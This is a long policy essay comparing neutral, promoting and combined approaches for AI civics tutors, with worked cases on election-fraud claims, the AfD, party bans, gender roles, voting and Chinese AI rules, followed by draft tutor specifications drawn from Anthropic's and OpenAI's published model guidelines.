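Suppose a school can choose among three tutors. A strictly neutral tutor endorses no answer to a question that divides the public politically, even a factual one. A promoting tutor tries to strengthen students' commitment to tolerance, accepting fair defeat, rejecting violence, equal rights and the rule of law. A combined tutor corrects false claims with evidence, argues openly for a short published list of norms, and lets students make up their own minds about laws and parties.

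### A stolen election

One student writes, "Trump really won in 2020. They stole it." Another writes that Elon Musk used his Starlink satellites to switch votes in 2024, a claim that spread among some of Kamala Harris's supporters after she lost.

A strictly neutral tutor tells students that people disagree and explains what each side believes. An obvious objection is that this gives an election rumour the same standing as a recount. Bezalel argues that conspiracy theories are so common that they will come up in class anyway, so the tutor can't avoid the problem by staying off the subject.

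The promoting tutor is meant to help both students trust honest elections, so it may wrongly suggest that fraud never matters. In 2018 a Republican led a congressional race in North Carolina by 905 votes, but the state board ordered a new election because an operative working for his campaign had run an illegal absentee-ballot scheme. In 2023 a judge ordered a new Democratic primary for mayor of Bridgeport, Connecticut, after videos appeared to show people stuffing absentee ballots into drop boxes. A student who has heard of either case has good reason to distrust a tutor that only offers reassurance.

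The combined tutor starts by asking what the student means by "stolen". If he means that somebody changed the count, the tutor can show him the evidence. Georgia's hand count confirmed Joe Biden's win there in 2020. Starlink doesn't count votes, and nearly all American votes leave a paper record that officials can check. In 2024 the federal election security agency found no sign of interference that materially affected the election, even though it was part of an administration whose party had just lost.

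But "stolen" can also mean that the rules were unfair, and both sides make a version of this claim. In 2020 Pennsylvania's highest court let mail ballots arrive up to three days after election day, which many Republicans considered illegal. About 10,000 ballots arrived in those three days. They can't have decided the result, because Biden won the state by about 80,000 votes and officials left them out of the certified presidential count.

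Many Democrats say that Georgia's 2018 election for governor was stolen from Stacey Abrams. She lost by about 55,000 votes to Brian Kemp, who oversaw the election as secretary of state. In 2017 his office had removed an estimated 107,000 people from the voter rolls after they had gone years without voting or contacting election officials. That is more than Kemp's lead, but nobody knows how many of those people were still eligible and wanted to vote, or whom they would have chosen. In 2022 a federal judge rejected the last claims in a lawsuit that a group founded by Abrams had brought over Georgia's voting rules.

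The tutor can therefore be firm about Pennsylvania. It should say that nobody has shown that the removals in Georgia changed the result, and that people reasonably disagree about whether such removals are fair. The Georgia answer is less certain because the evidence is weaker. A tutor that gave both answers with equal certainty to look balanced would misstate one of them.

This approach avoids both complaints. If the student still believes the election was stolen, the tutor can set that question aside and ask what a candidate should do after losing an honest count.

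### A norm that one party rejects

A student in Germany asks, "Can someone whose grandparents came from Turkey be a real German?" The constitution gives every citizen the same rights regardless of descent. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a political programme violates human dignity if it reserves full membership in the nation for people of German ancestry. The domestic security agency has accused the right-wing party AfD of holding such a view. The party rejects the accusation, but if voters believe it, stating the norm plainly could reduce the party's vote.

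German schools are already in a dispute about this. Max Heckel teaches crafts in Stendal, in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt. Wood and Mackenzie reported for Reuters in July 2026 that, by his account, a pupil asked him after a lesson whether he had voted for the AfD. He replied that he had not, partly because the security agency had classified it as extremist. Weeks later he received a formal warning for breaching political neutrality. He says he has since faced online abuse and threats of violence, and that someone vandalised his car.

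By early July more than 135,000 people had signed an open letter to Germany's education ministers in support of Heckel, according to News4teachers' *Schon mehr als 135.000 Menschen stellen sich hinter einen Lehrer* (2026). In November the school authority deleted the warning, citing the passage of time, about a month before a labour court was due to hear the case. Fromm (2026) reports in *Schulamt streicht Abmahnung eines Lehrers für Kritik an AfD* that Heckel was angry because he had wanted a ruling that would clarify teachers' legal position.

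Ulrich Siegmund, who led the AfD's campaign in Saxony-Anhalt, told Reuters that lessons should stay neutral "so that pupils can form their own views". This is close to Condorcet's argument for neutral teaching, and it deserves an answer whoever makes it. The party has also set up websites where people can report teachers. Staff at a Hamburg school objected in a 2018 open letter, writing that they taught pupils about hostility to press freedom and human rights in at least parts of the AfD. The party's group in the city parliament replied with *Offener Brief* (AfD-Fraktion Hamburg, 2018), which accused some teachers of treating the fight against the AfD as proof of their own virtue and called for critical but factual teaching.

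Some complaints would be fair if the allegations behind them were true. In March 2026 an AfD legislator in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern asked about allegations that teachers on the island of Usedom had worn clothing with the words "Fuck AfD" in class (Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, *Politische Neutralität an der Europäischen Gesamtschule Insel Usedom*, 2026). A slogan like that contains no argument for pupils to consider, and both policies would forbid it.

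The legal reply is that German schools have never had a duty to be neutral about the constitution. Hakuba argues that it is wrong, and itself unconstitutional, to conclude that schools must present contempt for human beings as a legitimate position. The teachers' union argues similarly in its guide, GEW (2026), which has a chapter called "The neutrality myth". But the guide warns that the legal position depends on the details of each case, and Heckel never got a ruling.

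A strictly neutral tutor would tell a student that some Germans define the nation by citizenship and others by descent. If her grandparents came from Turkey, the tutor would be treating her own membership of the nation as an open question. A tutor that promotes democratic commitments would tell her that she belongs and argue for equal citizenship, but the AfD could then complain that the school had bought software to argue against the party. In *Politische Bildung zwischen Apokalypse und Alltag*, Keßler (2025) raises a related concern that teaching meant to be critical can become dogmatic when educators start sorting pupils' attitudes into the right and wrong kinds of virtue.

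The combined tutor would also say yes and explain why, but it would not bring up any party. If the student asked about the AfD, it would give facts with their dates. By July 2026, a court had issued an interim order suspending the federal agency's classification of the party, while Saxony-Anhalt's own agency still classified the state branch as extremist. Siegmund calls the security services' assessment politically motivated. The tutor would also treat lower immigration and stricter asylum rules as open questions, since people can support both and still accept that all citizens are equal.

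That removes the accusation of campaigning, but not the effect on the party. If a party proposes lesser rights for some citizens, every good lesson on equal rights will hurt it. I don't think a school should avoid this effect, because any party could then remove a norm from lessons by attacking it. In Brandenburg the AfD has repeatedly targeted a network called School without Racism, according to News4teachers' *AfD versucht, „Schule ohne Rassismus“ aus Schulen zu drängen (mit Wirkung)* (2026). I don't think the party's opposition makes racism an open question for lessons.

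The AfD's plans are not neutral either. Its education policy in Saxony-Anhalt calls for a "patriotic cultural policy" with more attention to medieval rulers and Otto von Bismarck. The party won 43.8% of the vote there in September 2026, more than double its previous share but three seats short of a majority (Chatham House, *The AfD’s victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany*, 2026). In December, Siegmund became the first AfD politician to lead a German state (Deutschlandfunk, *Newsblog zur Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, 2026). His government can now influence what the state's schools, and any AI tutors they buy, treat as neutral.

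### Banning an anti-democratic party

Another German student asks, "If the AfD wants to end democracy, why don't we just ban it?"

Only Germany's Constitutional Court can ban a party, and Germans disagree about whether to seek a ban on the AfD. At least 1,051 lawyers and legal scholars demanded immediate proceedings in August 2026 (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsfahren gegen die AfD* (2026)). A month later, Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the court, called the idea unwise and said it had no chance (n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026)). In a May poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban, 38% supported one and 15% were undecided.

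The philosophical problem is the paradox of tolerance, which Karl Popper described in 1945 in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. A society that tolerates everyone also tolerates people who want to abolish tolerance, and if they win, tolerance disappears. Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, although people often quote him in support of silencing extremists. He claimed a right to use force if the intolerant refused to argue and taught their followers to answer arguments with violence.

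In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked whether an intolerant group may complain if others refuse to tolerate it, and whether others may suppress it. He thought the group may not complain, because a person can complain only when others violate a principle that the person accepts. But that doesn't give others the right to suppress the group. Its members are still citizens under a just constitution, and other citizens may limit their freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that liberty is in danger. Rawls also hoped that living under free institutions would gradually win the intolerant over, though he admitted that this might fail if a group was strong from the start or grew very quickly.

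Popper and Rawls could disagree about a party that never uses violence, argues its case on television, and plans to take over the courts after it wins. The party would probably not meet Popper's condition for using force against it, but it might meet Rawls's, depending on how likely it was to succeed.

The German Constitutional Court's current test resembles Rawls's. In 2017 the court found that the far-right NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order, but declined to ban it because it was too weak to have a real prospect of succeeding. This test makes bans hard to time, because a small party is too weak to ban and banning a large one would deprive millions of voters of the party they chose.

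The strictly neutral tutor handles a ban fairly well, because a ban is a question of institutional policy. The tutor can explain the law and the strongest arguments on each side. A critic might still object if the tutor described a plan to abolish elections as an ordinary part of a party's programme.

The tutor that promotes democratic commitments faces a harder problem because those commitments conflict. Equal rights and the rule of law may seem to favour a ban, while tolerance seems to oppose one. The least-liked-group method counts wanting to outlaw a group as intolerance, so a tutor tuned to raise tolerance scores would argue against a ban and so take a side in a live political dispute.

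The combined tutor defends one norm, that nobody may use power to abolish their opponents' rights. It gives the student Popper's and Rawls's arguments and asks her to apply them. A student who favours a ban has to say what evidence shows a danger to liberty, and one who opposes it has to say what would change his mind and whether there would still be time to act. The tutor should also question the "if" clause in the original message, since the AfD denies that it wants to end democracy and the court has not ruled on the matter. This answer avoids both complaints because the tutor teaches the reasons the decision depends on and leaves the decision open.

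### Religion and women's roles

A student writes, "In my religion men lead and women look after the home. Is that wrong?" Tolerance requires the student to respect other people's rights, but it doesn't require her to approve of how they live, or the tutor to approve of how her family lives.

Whether the tutor should argue depends on whether a belief denies anyone a right.

| The student writes | Does it deny anyone a right? | What the combined tutor does |
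|---|---|---|
| "Only men can be priests in my church" | No, because churches may choose their own clergy | Explains religious freedom and gives no verdict on the doctrine |
| "I want to stay home and raise children" | No | Treats it as her choice |
| "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" | Yes | Argues for equal rights and invites a reply |
| "My parents chose my husband and I can't refuse" | Yes, hers | Tells her that she may refuse and how to reach an adult who can help |

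The strictly neutral tutor would treat the third statement as one view among several wherever enough people held it. A girl who heard the same view at home would then find no support at school for her equal standing. The promoting tutor can go too far if its makers interpret "equal rights" broadly and have it criticise families in which the mother stays at home. Parents could reasonably complain that a public school had judged their religion.

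Rawls thought that a liberal society could accept a traditional division of work in the family as long as it was voluntary and left women's equal citizenship intact. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that this was too lenient, because children first learn about fairness at home and a girl who has seen only one kind of life has not really chosen it. Her argument is a good reason for the tutor to make sure every girl knows she may vote as she likes, own property, take a job and leave a marriage, but a weaker reason to tell her which life to choose.

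Some parents will object even to the information. In Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected in part because the Court had heard only one of the children say what she wanted. His point applies to a tutor too, since the student asking may disagree with her parents. The combined policy addresses the concerns of families who want respect for their way of life, but it cannot satisfy a family that rejects women's equal rights, and I don't think a public school should try to.

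### A student who sees no point in voting

A 17-year-old writes, "Why should I bother voting? One vote never changes anything."

He is nearly right about the arithmetic. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In a few states the chance was closer to 1 in 10 million. Local elections can be much closer. A 2017 race for Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie, so officials drew a name from a bowl. The Republican won the draw, which gave his party a 51–49 majority instead of an even split.

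A strictly neutral tutor would explain all this, present the arguments for and against a duty to vote, and stop there. Critics object that silence about participation has political effects of its own. Nonvoters in the United States are on average younger and poorer than voters, and politicians have less reason to listen to them. In 1997, the political scientist Arend Lijphart cited this inequality to argue for compulsory voting.

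The promoting tutor would urge the student to vote. But whether people have a duty to vote is an open moral question, and a person can accept election results without voting. Encouraging turnout can also help one party. If a tutor raises turnout by 4 percentage points among 100,000 students old enough to vote, it adds 4,000 voters. If they split 55% to 45%, one party gains a net 400 votes.

The party that gains from higher turnout can change between elections. The Pew Research Center found that Americans who didn't vote in 2020 preferred Biden to Trump by 46% to 35%. In 2024, nonvoters preferred Trump to Harris by 44% to 40%. A school that used the same lesson to urge everyone to vote in both years would probably have helped Democrats slightly in 2020 and Republicans slightly in 2024. This is a reason to judge such a lesson by its aim and its treatment of students. A tutor that remembered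 students' opinions and encouraged only those on one side to vote would not be neutral.

How a tutor encourages voting also matters. In a 2006 experiment, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some Michigan households a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted before and promised an updated list after the election. The letter raised turnout by about 8 percentage points. A tutor could apply similar pressure by asking students every week whether they had registered. This might get them to vote, but it would not help them think about why people vote.

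The combined tutor tells every student how and when to register. Even Texas, whose legislature restricts political activity in class, requires high schools to offer registration forms to eligible students at least twice a year. The tutor then gives this student reasons for and against voting. A single vote almost never decides a presidential election, but a group that rarely votes loses influence, and people can vote to support a cause they expect to lose. If he still decides not to vote, the tutor hasn't failed. This approach resolves most of both complaints, although a lesson that raises turnout may still affect a close race.

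### A tutor under one-party rule

Suppose a student in China asks a tutor, "Why can't another party govern?"

China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. To test compliance, a 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer.

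In a one-party state, a strictly neutral tutor would present the cases for one-party rule and for competitive elections with equal care, which the authorities could treat as incitement. A tutor that promotes democracy would argue that opponents should have the right to organise and win power. This is riskier still for the company, and also for the student, whose messages the school or the police may be able to read. People in that country may also object that they never asked a foreign company to promote democracy in their schools.

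The company could not avoid the problem with a general rule that a tutor should teach the official values of the country it is in, because the tutor would then teach a German student that voters may remove the government and a Chinese student that they may not. The rule looks reasonable in Germany, where teachers must support the constitution. But China's constitution also has official values, and it describes the leadership of the Communist Party as the defining feature of Chinese socialism.

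These cases differ in whether the values taught let students challenge those in power. A student who accepts the rule of law in the sense used earlier can demand that officials obey the courts, but loyalty to a ruling party gives a student no grounds to challenge that party. The names of the values don't show this difference, since China's 12 core socialist values also include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law.

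The rule would still fail if it were limited to democracies, because an elected government can also adopt partisan values, and the tutor would then have to change its lessons after each election. Saxony-Anhalt's new government could make its patriotic programme official, but that would not make it a democratic commitment. Official approval is not enough to justify a norm. The norm should also bind the people in power, give their opponents the same rights, and leave students free to argue against it, as the norm of accepting fair defeat does. Loyalty to a ruling party meets none of these conditions.

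No combined policy works here, because the law forbids part of what such a policy requires. A company could sell a tutor that explains how local elections work and tells students when it may not discuss a subject. That would at least avoid lying, but students would hear the official view everywhere else, and the tutor's silence would support it. If the company stays away, students will probably use a local tutor that argues for the party. I think the company should refuse to have its tutor argue for party loyalty or deny well-documented events, even if it loses the market. Withholding its own product requires much less authority than persuading another country's students.

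One country's censorship rules can also affect schools abroad. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download, and users soon found that it avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The American company Perplexity retrained a version to answer them. A school whose tutor runs on a downloaded model should test the tutor on subjects that are censored in the country where the model was made.

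### Which conflicts remain

Separating facts from norms resolves most of the dispute about stolen elections. The tutor can use evidence to correct a false claim about the count, whichever side makes it, and discuss separately what losing candidates should do. For the question about women's roles, the tutor instead separates other people's rights, which it defends, from a student's own beliefs about how to live, which it does not try to change.

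Teaching reasons instead of conclusions works for party bans and voting because people who share democratic commitments can disagree about both. The tutor can explain what the choice depends on without pushing the student towards one side.

Two conflicts remain. If a party rejects equal citizenship, a tutor cannot defend that norm without affecting the party's prospects. A school in a democracy can accept this if it publishes the norm in advance and applies it to every party. Under one-party rule, the people who control the schools can forbid both neutrality and democratic commitments. Better instructions to the tutor cannot fix that, so its makers have to decide whether to offer it there.

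## How each policy would be written into an AI tutor

Once a school has chosen a policy, it still has to turn it into instructions that a model can follow and a parent can check. The tutor's underlying model already has its developer's rules on politics, and some of those rules interfere with the school's policy.

### The developers' rules on politics

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to steer users towards its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as steering.

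| Subject | Askell and colleagues, for Claude | OpenAI, for its models |
|---|---|---|
| Political disagreement | Give balanced information in neutral words | Explain the main views without taking a side |
| The model's own opinion | Don't volunteer it; if asked, the model may decline while admitting it has one | "I don't have any opinions on that" is an acceptable reply |
| Settled facts | State them plainly, even if some people dislike them | Follow the evidence and avoid "false neutrality" |
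| Changes by a school or company | Most defaults, within limits on deception and manipulation | The balance rule itself, if the instruction is explicit |
| Users under 18 | Adjust to signs that the user is a minor | Extra principles for ages 13 to 17 |
| Commitments that are not neutral | Don't help anyone take power illegitimately | Call slavery and genocide wrong; don't help erode civic participation |

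The two companies define balance slightly differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets equal depth for opposing views as the standard. OpenAI asks for the strongest arguments on each side, but gives each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If 80% of adults opposed votes at 16, a tutor that allocated space by acceptance alone would write four paragraphs against the idea for every one in favour. Under OpenAI's approach, a school that prefers equal depth would have to request it.

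OpenAI ranks instructions at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. "Developer" means the customer who builds on the model, so a school's system prompt belongs at that level. The balance rule is one level lower, at the user level, so an explicit instruction from either the school or the student can override it. OpenAI gives the example of a company that tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it answers no and argues against it, and the user may never learn why. Anthropic says customers who build on Claude can likewise configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

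A school can't rely on the developer's default to keep a vendor's tutor neutral. The school also has to repeat the balance rule in its own system prompt, because otherwise a student can turn the rule off by typing "stop being balanced". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company requires an explicit instruction so that any departure from objectivity is visible. However, the departure is visible only to whoever wrote the instruction, who in a school is rarely the student.

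Some limits also apply to the school. Under the constitution, Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to manipulate users against their interests. OpenAI has a root-level rule, which no customer can change, against content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups.

Both documents contain commitments that are not neutral between democracy and its rivals. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by how people gained it, whether elections, courts and other checks still constrain it, and whether they use it openly. They also ask it to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. This duty to withhold help does not require Claude to persuade a sceptical student that elections are worth having. A school with a promotion policy has to add that instruction itself.

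The rules for minors offer a civics tutor little guidance. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for teenagers, added in December 2025, on self-harm, sexual and violent roleplay, dangerous activities and drugs. The summary doesn't mention politics. An August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false premises. This is more relevant to civics because students often include a disputed claim in a question ("Why did nobody stop them stealing it?").

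The habits Anthropic has trained into Claude may also get in the way. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for a set of traits that includes a belief that its role is "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". A good civics teacher routinely challenges students' beliefs, even under a neutrality policy. Anthropic calls its list of traits experimental and revises it regularly. It also reinforces even-handedness through the system prompt on its own website, but a tutor built directly on the model would not receive that prompt. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so a school whose vendor uses a specialised model should ask which rules apply.

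Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds rules against using Claude to run deceptive campaigns, commit voter fraud or spread misleading information about how to vote. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) reports that a further update in October tightened the rules on election targeting. For the US midterms, Anthropic also planned to show a link on Claude's website to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, to anyone who asked about registration or polling places. A neutral tutor could copy that feature, because it helps students who want to vote without telling the others that they should.

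### iCivics and the federal order

iCivics does not define the nonpartisanship and pluralism to which its AI principles commit it. Suppose a student writes that members of a small religious sect should not hold public office. Nonpartisanship gives a tutor no guidance, since neither party is involved. Pluralism could mean defending the sect's equal rights, or it could mean treating the student's opinion as one more view in a diverse class.

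The organisation's rules about human involvement are more definite. Educators help develop every tool, and an Independent Review Council of educators, researchers and civic leaders helps revise the approach. A human must also mediate any use of AI within the organisation, including through quality control. That is practical for lesson materials, which staff can read before release, but much harder for a tutor that answers a student at ten at night. People therefore have to check the tutor's instructions beforehand and its transcripts afterwards.

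The July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms.

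The order does not cover a school district that buys a tutor with its own money. It would probably cover the Defense Department, which runs about 160 schools for military families. It may also affect other schools indirectly, if a developer adjusts a model to win federal contracts and then sells the same model to everyone. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It offers no example from the right, and would need a list of them to pass the test of swapping the parties.

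Disclosing a promotion policy has a legal use as well as an ethical one, because the policy might then still comply. If an official decided that teaching tolerance was an ideological judgement, the school could point out that it had told every student about the policy.

### What a specification has to contain

OpenAI's useful standard for a rule is that one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader can clearly recognise as following or breaking the rule. "Be politically neutral" fails this standard because one teacher would expect the tutor to say nothing about the attack on the Capitol, a second would expect a timeline, and a third would expect the views of both parties.

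A workable specification first states which subjects it covers. Otherwise, a tutor might apply its rules on elections to a maths problem about income tax, or fail to apply them to a history essay on Reconstruction. The specification then lists the tutor's commitments in exact words. Even a neutrality policy needs a short list, because a tutor without one would have to treat whether slavery was wrong as an open question. The specification also has to name the sources that settle factual claims and require the tutor to give the dates of those sources.

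The rule must also limit how the tutor persuades students, allowing reasons and evidence but not flattery, fear or hidden aims. As a practical check, Askell and colleagues suggest that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. Hackenburg's experiments found that piling up facts persuades people, so the rule should stop a tutor from giving far more facts for one side of an open question than for the other. It should also forbid choosing replies by how much they are likely to change a student's views.

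To disclose a tutor's rules, a school has to do more than post a file. OpenAI's models keep system prompts private by default, and OpenAI advises its customers to mark the parts that users may see. A school that forgets to do this could promise parents openness and then supply a tutor that refuses to show a student its rules. The rules should also fit on a page or two, because length is another obstacle to disclosure. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes comments in which critics argue that if Anthropic thought its constitution was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version for ordinary readers.

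The document also needs a reply for students who ask what the tutor thinks. The developers' defaults differ on this, and "I have no opinions" may be false if researchers have measured a political lean in the model. "The school has asked me not to take sides on this" is true whether or not the model has opinions.

Finally, the clauses will sometimes conflict, so someone has to rank them in advance. When two of OpenAI's root-level rules conflict, its models default to doing nothing. That default is sensible for dangerous requests but works poorly in a civics lesson, where a tutor's silence is not neutral.

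### Two drafts

The first draft is for a neutrality policy. It uses even-handedness as its sense of neutrality and still corrects factual errors.

- N1. These rules cover every reply about government, elections, laws, rights, parties or candidates.
- N2. Treat a factual claim as settled if certified results, recounts, court findings on the evidence or official investigations establish it. Name the source and its date. Otherwise, explain what is known and what is not.
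- N3. On what people or governments should do, present the main positions with equal care and recommend none. The only exceptions are the questions on List A, such as whether slavery was wrong.
- N4. Ask for reasons and test them equally hard on every side. Do not flatter, frighten or pressure the student.
- N5. Show these rules to anyone who asks. If a student asks for your view, say that the school has told you not to give one.
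- N6. If clauses conflict, N2 comes before N3. If you still cannot follow a rule, tell the student and suggest asking the teacher.

The second draft is for a promotion policy.

- P1. Argue for these commitments and no others: people have the same civil rights as their opponents; losers accept the results of honest elections; nobody uses violence to win a political dispute in a democracy; officials and citizens obey the courts. Apply each one to every party.
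- P2. Handle facts as in N2.
- P3. On every other question about laws, parties or candidates, follow N3.
- P4. When you argue for a commitment, name it, give reasons, and state the best objection. Use the same arguments whatever the student's party, race or religion. Never mark a student on agreement, and move on if the student asks to.
- P5. At the start of the course, tell students and parents which commitments you argue for and who chose them. On anything else, decline to give a view.
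- P6. If two commitments conflict, or if applying one would mean endorsing a law or a party, explain the conflict and follow P3.

Suppose a state has just elected a governor by 6,000 votes. A hand recount confirmed the result, and a judge heard the evidence of fraud and rejected it. A student whose party lost writes: "My dad says they cheated, so our side shouldn't accept it. They shouldn't get to hold a victory rally either. And we need to ban mail voting. Don't you agree?"

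| Part of the message | Neutrality draft | Promotion draft |
|---|---|---|
| They cheated | The tutor explains the recount and the ruling, and that neither found fraud that changed the result (N2) | The same (P2) |
| Our side shouldn't accept it | The tutor explains why losers usually concede and why some refuse, then asks the student to judge (N3) | The tutor argues that a side that expects its opponents to accept defeat should do so too, then gives the best objection (P1, P4) |
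| They shouldn't hold a rally | The tutor explains that the First Amendment protects the rally (N2) and presents the arguments about whether it should (N3) | The tutor explains the law (P2) and argues that opponents keep the same rights as anyone else (P1) |
| We should ban mail voting | The tutor gives the best case on each side (N3) | The same (P3) |
| Don't you agree? | The tutor explains that the school has told it not to give a view (N5) | The tutor names the commitments it argues for and declines to take a side on mail voting (P5) |

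Both tutors give identical replies about fraud and mail voting, so both tell the student that his father is wrong about the count. A school that chooses neutrality to avoid complaints from parents will still get some. Both tutors should correct the claim without commenting on the father.

The drafts differ only on the two norms, and even there the promotion draft depends on the recount having finished. If it had not, P2 would require the tutor to explain that nobody yet knew whether the count was right. The tutor would also have to say that the commitment to accept honest results did not yet require the student to accept this one.

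### Words that stay vague

Neither draft uses the word "contested", although it is the natural word for N3 and Askell and colleagues use it in the constitution. The word would also cover the 2020 result, which voters contest but the evidence settles. Instead, N2 covers facts and N3 covers questions of what people should do. The phrase "the main positions" is still somewhat vague, but a school can narrow it with examples. For the voting age, it could tell the tutor to include 16 and 18 and mention local-only voting, but to leave out voting at 12 unless a student raises it.

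"Promote" is worse, because it covers everything from mentioning a norm to drilling it. P4 replaces it with actions that a reader could find in a transcript, such as naming the commitment and stating an objection. Paired examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies also help, particularly in borderline cases. In an OpenAI example that suits a civics tutor well, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. In the acceptable reply, the assistant says "Absolutely!" and describes what people value about the day. In the unacceptable one, it lectures the user on the nation's failings and implies that there is a correct way to celebrate. A school could add the reverse case, in which a student asks whether it is okay to skip the fireworks and the tutor wrongly lectures her on patriotism.

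For the commitment to accept honest results, the tutor's instructions might include a good and a bad reply to a student who says her candidate should sue. The good reply explains how election lawsuits work and what evidence a judge would need, while the bad one tells her that suing undermines democracy. Without these examples, a tutor told to encourage acceptance of defeat could easily give the bad reply.

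"Extremist" is the riskiest of these words, because whoever applies it can exclude an opponent from the lesson. OpenAI's root-level rule narrows it to agendas "that promote violence". A school could rely on an official source, such as a government's list of terrorist organisations or a security agency's classification. But a court can suspend a classification, as one did with the federal agency's label for the AfD, and a government can add its critics to a list. Describing conduct is safer because the draft then doesn't have to specify who is an extremist. A tutor can explain what a group believes, and P1 requires it to argue against violence or unequal rights, whoever proposes them.

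Each added example makes a document longer and covers only similar cases. OpenAI publishes few examples and uses larger sets of test questions to cover other cases. A school could do the same, with perhaps a dozen example pairs in the public document.

### When the layers clash

A school's instruction can accidentally override a developer's default that the school would have wanted to keep. OpenAI's models treat whether slavery was wrong as a question with a clear answer, but that default is part of the same user-level rule as political balance. If N3 had no List A, the school's instruction to recommend nothing on moral questions could override that default, and the tutor might then give two sides on slavery.

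In other cases the developer's rule overrides the school's. Suppose a school tells its tutor to promote tolerance by quoting Ronald Reagan to conservative students and Barack Obama to liberal ones. A teacher might call that good teaching. OpenAI's root-level rule forbids political content aimed at a demographic group in order to manipulate its views, and one of the company's examples shows how strictly it interprets the rule. A 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may offer general arguments and relevant information, but not persuasion tailored to him, even at his request. It isn't clear whether the rule treats tolerance as a political view. P4 avoids the question by giving every student the same arguments. This probably makes the tutor only slightly less persuasive, since tailoring added little in Hackenburg's experiments.

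OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda in itself, because refusal supports the status quo. But the rule against refusing is only a guideline, the lowest level of authority, so a school that fears a state law can have its tutor avoid race or gender. Under the constitution, Claude would also follow such an instruction, but it would tell the student that it can't help with the subject so that she can ask someone else. When a law is the reason for an omission, OpenAI also requires the model to indicate what type of information it left out and why. A school should put the same duty in its own document so that students know when a subject is missing and can look it up in the library.

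Clashes between a policy and the model's training are the hardest to notice, because no written rule is broken and a school can't find the problem by rereading its prompt. For example, a promotion draft requires the tutor to argue that losing candidates should concede, but the model's training has rewarded it for not challenging anyone's beliefs. The tutor may then follow P1 in form but add so many qualifications that the student can't tell it is arguing for anything. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match its specification, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

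The school's instructions no longer apply when a student closes the tutor and opens ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised not to use its own system messages there to deliberately compromise objectivity, so the student should get OpenAI's default approach to balance, but without the school's list of commitments, its sources or its rule about marks.

### Who writes the document and who can change it

A developer has the most skill at writing such rules and can test them before release. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and anyone in the company can propose a change. Staff from many departments approve the final version, but students, parents and voters have no vote on it. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), a critical profile in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, draws attention to the small group of ethicists who shape Claude's values.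 Gutmann's objection to unaccountable authority over schooling would apply however good their judgement was.

Publishing the policy helps a little. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains that a public document lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and respond to it. Anthropic has also brought in outside reviewers with different politics for its work on free expression, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project. But the company chose the reviewers and is free to ignore them.

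A school board answers to local voters, and a parent can speak at its next meeting. But a board might write the document to favor its own majority, and Torres's survey suggests that voters may not punish a slant toward their own views. Few of the country's roughly 13,000 districts have anyone who knows how a system prompt interacts with a model's training. Many would probably copy the vendor's template, which would return control to the company.

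A state could afford the expertise and give every district the same text. It could also write the governing party's views into every tutor at once, the kind of control West German educators feared in the 1970s. Texas rewrote its law on controversial topics within months. A state that rewrote its tutors' instructions could change what students hear overnight, with no teacher to apply the new rule sensibly.

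A panel of randomly chosen citizens has no election to win. Developers have tried versions of such a panel. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and the result had only about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own principles. This suggests that panels can add to what developers write themselves. But the organisers decide which questions the panel considers, the panel disbands afterwards, and its majority can overlook a small religious minority as easily as any other majority can.

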